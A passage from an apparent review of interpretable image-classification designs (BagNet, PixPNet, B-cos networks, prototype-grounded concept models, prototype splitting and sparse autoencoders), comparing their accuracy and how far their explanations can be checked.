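Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *EPIC*, although they aimed to improve explanations. They transform a trained classifier's features with an invertible matrix that the last layer cancels, the same change that earlier gave two classifiers with identical scores different nearest neighbours. They use it to find features whose most activating images look coherent. For a photograph of a blue jay, the original features led to apparently random images, and the new ones led to images that resembled parts of the bird. Viewers would surely prefer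 the second set, but both sets describe the same classifier, and its predictions give no reason to choose between them.

People's success at a task is not evidence that an explanation is correct either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which participants often classified images correctly despite badly placed heatmaps, probably because they could recognise the pictures unaided. The prototype with the red eye responded to the stripes around the eye, but it would have passed any test of whether people found its matches convincing, as long as the matches came from birds with red eyes.

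A study that asks people to find faulty prototypes still depends on someone deciding which prototypes are faulty. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added misleading patches to bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet on them and asked users to remove the prototypes that had learned the patches. The researchers had looked through all 1,509 prototypes and identified 27 that users should remove, each with its box entirely on a patch. A list made this way would have left out the stop-sign prototypes that had encoded a yellow square without highlighting it.

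## Models built so that their features can be checked

A viewer can't verify a box or a heatmap if the backbone is free to compute each feature from any pixels in any way. Some designers therefore restrict the backbone, which Geirhos and colleagues also recommend. Others tie the features to pictures that a person can inspect, and still others try to interpret the features of an existing backbone.

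### Limiting each feature to a small patch

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a ResNet-50 with many of its three-pixel-wide filters replaced by filters one pixel wide, which do not mix neighbouring positions. Each final feature depends only on a square patch of the image, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in different versions of the network. A linear classifier gives every patch a score for every class, and the image's score for a class is the average over all patches.

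In BagNet, the location claim holds by construction, because pixels outside a patch have no influence on that patch's score. Hiding the surroundings during training, as Sacha and colleagues did, only weakens the influence of pixels outside the box. The score claim also covers more than in ProtoPNet, because anyone can add up the evidence patch by patch.

A patch contributes the same amount whatever else is in the picture. Write $\ell(x)$ for a class score and $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ for changes to separate places in the image. If the changes are more than a patch width apart, then

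$$\ell(x) - \ell\Bigl(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \bigl(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\bigr).$$

If painting a woodpecker's head grey lowers BagNet's woodpecker score by 2 points and painting its tail grey lowers it by 1, doing both lowers it by exactly 3. Because these effects simply add, BagNet ignores how parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

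On ImageNet, BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of images when it used 33-pixel patches and 80.5% when it used 17-pixel patches. The second figure matches that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. BagNet processes about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks its feature grid less.

Knowing where the evidence is in an image is sometimes enough to answer a question. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a task that seemed to require following a closed contour across the whole image. BagNet performed well on it, so local features must be partly sufficient. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often recognises the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The patches show where this evidence is, but not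 whether the network responds to the colour of the skin or to the parallel edges of the fingers, since a deep network still turns each patch into features.

### Exact boxes for prototypes

Carmichael and colleagues apply the same idea to prototypes. Their network, PixPNet, ends the backbone at an earlier layer and draws each box around the matching cell's whole receptive field. The table gives results on the bird photographs, with Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores.

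| Backbone and last layer used | Average receptive field, share of image | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 45.0% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 69.5% | 51.6% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| ResNeXt, third block | 100% | 81.8% | 56.4% | 64.7% |

Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts. The first version comes close to doing so, since its average receptive field has the area of a square about 70 pixels wide. The field covers half the picture in the second version and all of it in the last, where the box is correct but doesn't show where the evidence is. The version with the smallest field is about six points less accurate than the one with the largest, although the different backbones may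 explain some of that gap. The smallest-field version's matches also move to other body parts more often when the researchers add noise.

PixPNet's head adds up the ten similarities for each class. Carmichael and colleagues say this reduces each explanation from 4,000 numbers to ten. Those ten numbers determine the class's score, but showing that they are sufficient for the prediction also requires limits on the other classes' similarities.

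### Collapsing the network into one linear map

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, keep the large receptive fields and change the arithmetic. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds the products, which gives the lengths of the two vectors times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at one and raises the cosine to a power $B$:

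$$\lVert x \rVert \, \lvert \cos(x,w) \rvert^{B} \times \operatorname{sign}(\cos(x,w)).$$

With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 gives 81% of the largest possible output and a cosine of 0.3 gives 9%. Large outputs therefore require training to align the weights with patterns that occur in the images.

For any given input, the unit does the same as a linear unit with weights $\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1} w$. A stack of such layers multiplies out to a single matrix, so the whole network computes

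$$f(x) = W(x)\,x.$$

The row of $W(x)$ for a class can be displayed as a colour picture. Multiplying each pixel's values by their weights in that row gives the pixel's contribution to the class score. In a network without bias terms (constants that a layer adds regardless of the input), these contributions add up exactly to the score.

Exactness alone doesn't make the map readable. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that an ordinary ReLU network also has such a matrix for every input, exact except for its biases. They compared the maps by arranging nine images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right image. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 21.4% and a B-cos version 87.4%, while an even spread would score 11%. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graph networks, also attributes the difference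 to alignment between weights and inputs. The grid test is coarse, because a map could pass it by highlighting a watermark on the right image. Böhle and colleagues found several units that respond preferentially to watermarks.

Arya and colleagues also convert trained networks, by removing the biases, setting $B$ to 2 and training further. The table compares accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
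|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Tiny vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Base vision transformer | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Most of these networks lose little or no accuracy when converted, but the strongest one lost 3.6 points. The weaker ones improved, perhaps partly because of the extra training. In the first implementation, B-cos units also made training and use up to 60% slower.

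In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) report a case in which exact maps were almost useless. A ResNet-18 had learned to give every class a high score based on the edges of the picture, then use the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Its maps correctly highlighted the edges of every image. The maps concentrated on the objects after the researchers changed the training targets so that the network no longer gained by pushing the wrong classes' scores far below zero.

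A pixel's contribution also differs from the effect of changing that pixel, so a pixel with no contribution can still affect the score. For example, a unit with weights (1, 0), $B = 2$ and input (3, 4) outputs 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, because the input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6. The map assigns all of this output to the first input and none to the second. Yet setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then points exactly along the weights. B-cos networks extend the score claim down to the pixels, but they don't establish the location claim in the sense that BagNet does.

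### Turning prototypes back into pictures

ProtoPNet's forerunner instead made its prototypes checkable with a decoder, a network that turns a stored vector back into a whole image that a person can look at. But added noise made this network match a 2 with a prototype of a 0, so being able to see a prototype doesn't guarantee that the match is sensible. The decoder is also a trained network, and its image may leave out something that the vector contains.

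Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, address the second problem and add named concepts. Their model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts and blanks out everything else in each part.
2. An encoder turns each part into a vector and compares it with the stored prototypes.
3. Every prototype has a picture and a list of concepts. Each part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it matches, rounded to yes or no.
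4. A final classifier predicts the label from these yes-or-no values.

The model decodes each prototype's learned vector into a picture, encodes the picture again and uses the result in place of the original vector, so the prototype can't hold information that is missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the researchers also replace each prototype with the closest part of a training image, which keeps the pictures realistic.

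A user can read the pictures and concepts side by side in a table. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then for this model "red" means looking like one of those two pictures. The sufficiency claim holds for concepts because the rounded values determine the label, so no information can leak through intermediate scores. The location claim holds for the encoder's input, but the segmentation network has processed the whole image, so the outline it draws could carry information from elsewhere.

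On the birds, the model reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a standard concept bottleneck and 64.5% for an unrestricted network. This version treated the whole photograph as one part, so it did not guarantee where in the photograph a feature came from. On photographs of celebrities, the model scored 83.0% against the bottleneck's 84.0%, and its concepts were 2.8 points less accurate.

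In the most useful experiment, the researchers trained the model on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels, so some prototypes paired a picture of one digit with the label of another. As expected, deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The mismatches in the table were therefore real faults in the model.

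The table does not define "looks like". One prototype for the celebrity photographs shows blond, wavy hair with a fringe and lists all three concepts. If the encoder matches a new part to it by colour alone, the model will also report waves and a fringe. Colamonaco and colleagues' training, unlike ProtoPNet's, penalises pixel differences between a part and the prototype's picture, which gives the encoder a reason to match things that look alike. But the encoder is still a deep network, and a person can check its matches only by trying images.

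Grouping features into concepts doesn't provide this kind of check by itself. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues) clusters the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 into concepts and illustrates them with descriptions such as "shiny metal grille". The model's head also adds evidence from features outside the discovered parts, so the listed concepts don't account for the whole score.

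### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

A user can delete a prototype that matches both heads and wings, but the classifier may need both features. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method that lets the user split the prototype instead. It starts from a trained PIP-Net and shows the patches that activate the prototype most. The user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. The program then copies the prototype and its weights in the classification layer, freezes the rest of the network, and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B. Finally, it retrains the two copies' weights in the classification layer. PIP-Net's similarities in each cell add up to one, so raising one copy's share tends to lower the other's.

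A program picked out ten bird prototypes whose patches fell into clearly different groups. Splitting them raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so a user probably can't clean up every prototype without losing accuracy.

The user study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. On the bird dataset, participants judged 91.7% of the selected prototypes to be inconsistent and rated 88.3% of the results as more consistent after the split. The 88.3% figure may be inflated because the people who had chosen the two concepts also judged the outcome. On the pet dataset, two users agreed on the labels only 50% of the time, possibly because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts.

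Splitting improves the evidence for the claim about meaning only for the patches that someone looked at. It does not make a prototype's box more reliable.

### Translating an existing backbone

All these designs change the classifier. A *sparse autoencoder* leaves it alone and tries to translate its features. Researchers run many images through the backbone and train a small network on the resulting feature vectors. The first half turns a vector $z$ into a long list of activations $u_j$, nearly all of them zero, and the second half rebuilds the vector from a *dictionary* of directions $d_j$:

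$$z \approx \sum_j u_j d_j.$$

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the backbone's features accurately using only a few active directions at a time. The aim is for each direction to represent one thing, such as stripes, even if the backbone's own features mix several. A person then names each direction by looking at the images that activate it most. The classifier's accuracy is unaffected as long as it keeps using the original features, since the reconstructed ones are only approximate. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested the method on four large vision models and found it promising for extracting concepts at scale, but also found that unstable training was a serious problem.

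The instability arises because the same vector can be decomposed in more than one way. For example, (1, 1) can be the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a single direction of its own. The better choice depends on the other vectors in the data, and several dictionaries may do about equally well. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) cites two research groups who found that runs with different random starts produce substantially different dictionaries. An engineer who identifies a "curved beak" direction in one run may therefore not find it in the next, even though the backbone is the same.

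*Archetypal SAE* proposes to stabilise the dictionary by building its directions from mixtures of real data points. *Ablating Archetypes* argues that the apparent improvement comes from how training starts and how agreement is measured. Researchers usually pair up the directions from two runs and compute cosine similarities, which can be misleading if all the directions lie near the average of the data. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the 10 they share, they are at right angles. Two runs could therefore appear to agree even if everything that distinguishes one direction from another had changed.

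If the autoencoder is attached just before a linear head with class weights $w_k$, removing direction $j$ lowers the score of class $k$ by exactly $u_j\, w_k \cdot d_j$, whatever the direction is named. A drop in the woodpecker score after removing "red head" therefore confirms that the direction matters for that class, but not that it represents red heads. To test the name, the engineer has to repaint the head another color and check that $u_j$ falls, and also check that $u_j$ stays high for red heads on other birds. Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from sparse autoencoders on language models. Image backbones may differ, but that result is a reason to test the names before relying on them.

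### What carries over to the next image

The strongest objection to all these designs is that an exact account of the model's output for one image doesn't show what a feature means or what the model will do with another image. In the B-cos example, the map for the input (3, 4) is exact for that input, but using it to predict the output for (3, 0) gives 1.8, when the true output is 3.

Böhle and colleagues reply that the map reflects weights the network has learned, and that the patterns hold across images. For each of five units, they examined 100 images and found that the maps reliably highlighted the same concept, such as wheels or eyes, despite changes in colour, size and pose. This is better evidence than a single picture, but they seem to have used the images that activate each unit most, so its moderate responses remain unknown. Brendel and Bethge make a narrower claim. They define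 interpretability as the way evidence from patches combines, and warn that images with similar features may share nothing a person would recognise. Carmichael and colleagues accept that prototype networks still differ from people in what they treat as similar, and call for user studies.

The objection is right about meaning but too sweeping about other images. If an engineer paints the woodpecker's head grey, every BagNet patch that doesn't touch the head keeps its score, so she only needs to rerun the patches that do. Suppose she wants to try ten versions each of the head, the wing and the tail, which are far enough apart that no patch includes parts of two. She would have to run all 1,000 combinations through an ordinary backbone, because the changes might interact. With BagNet, she can work out the exact score for every combination from the original and 30 altered photographs.
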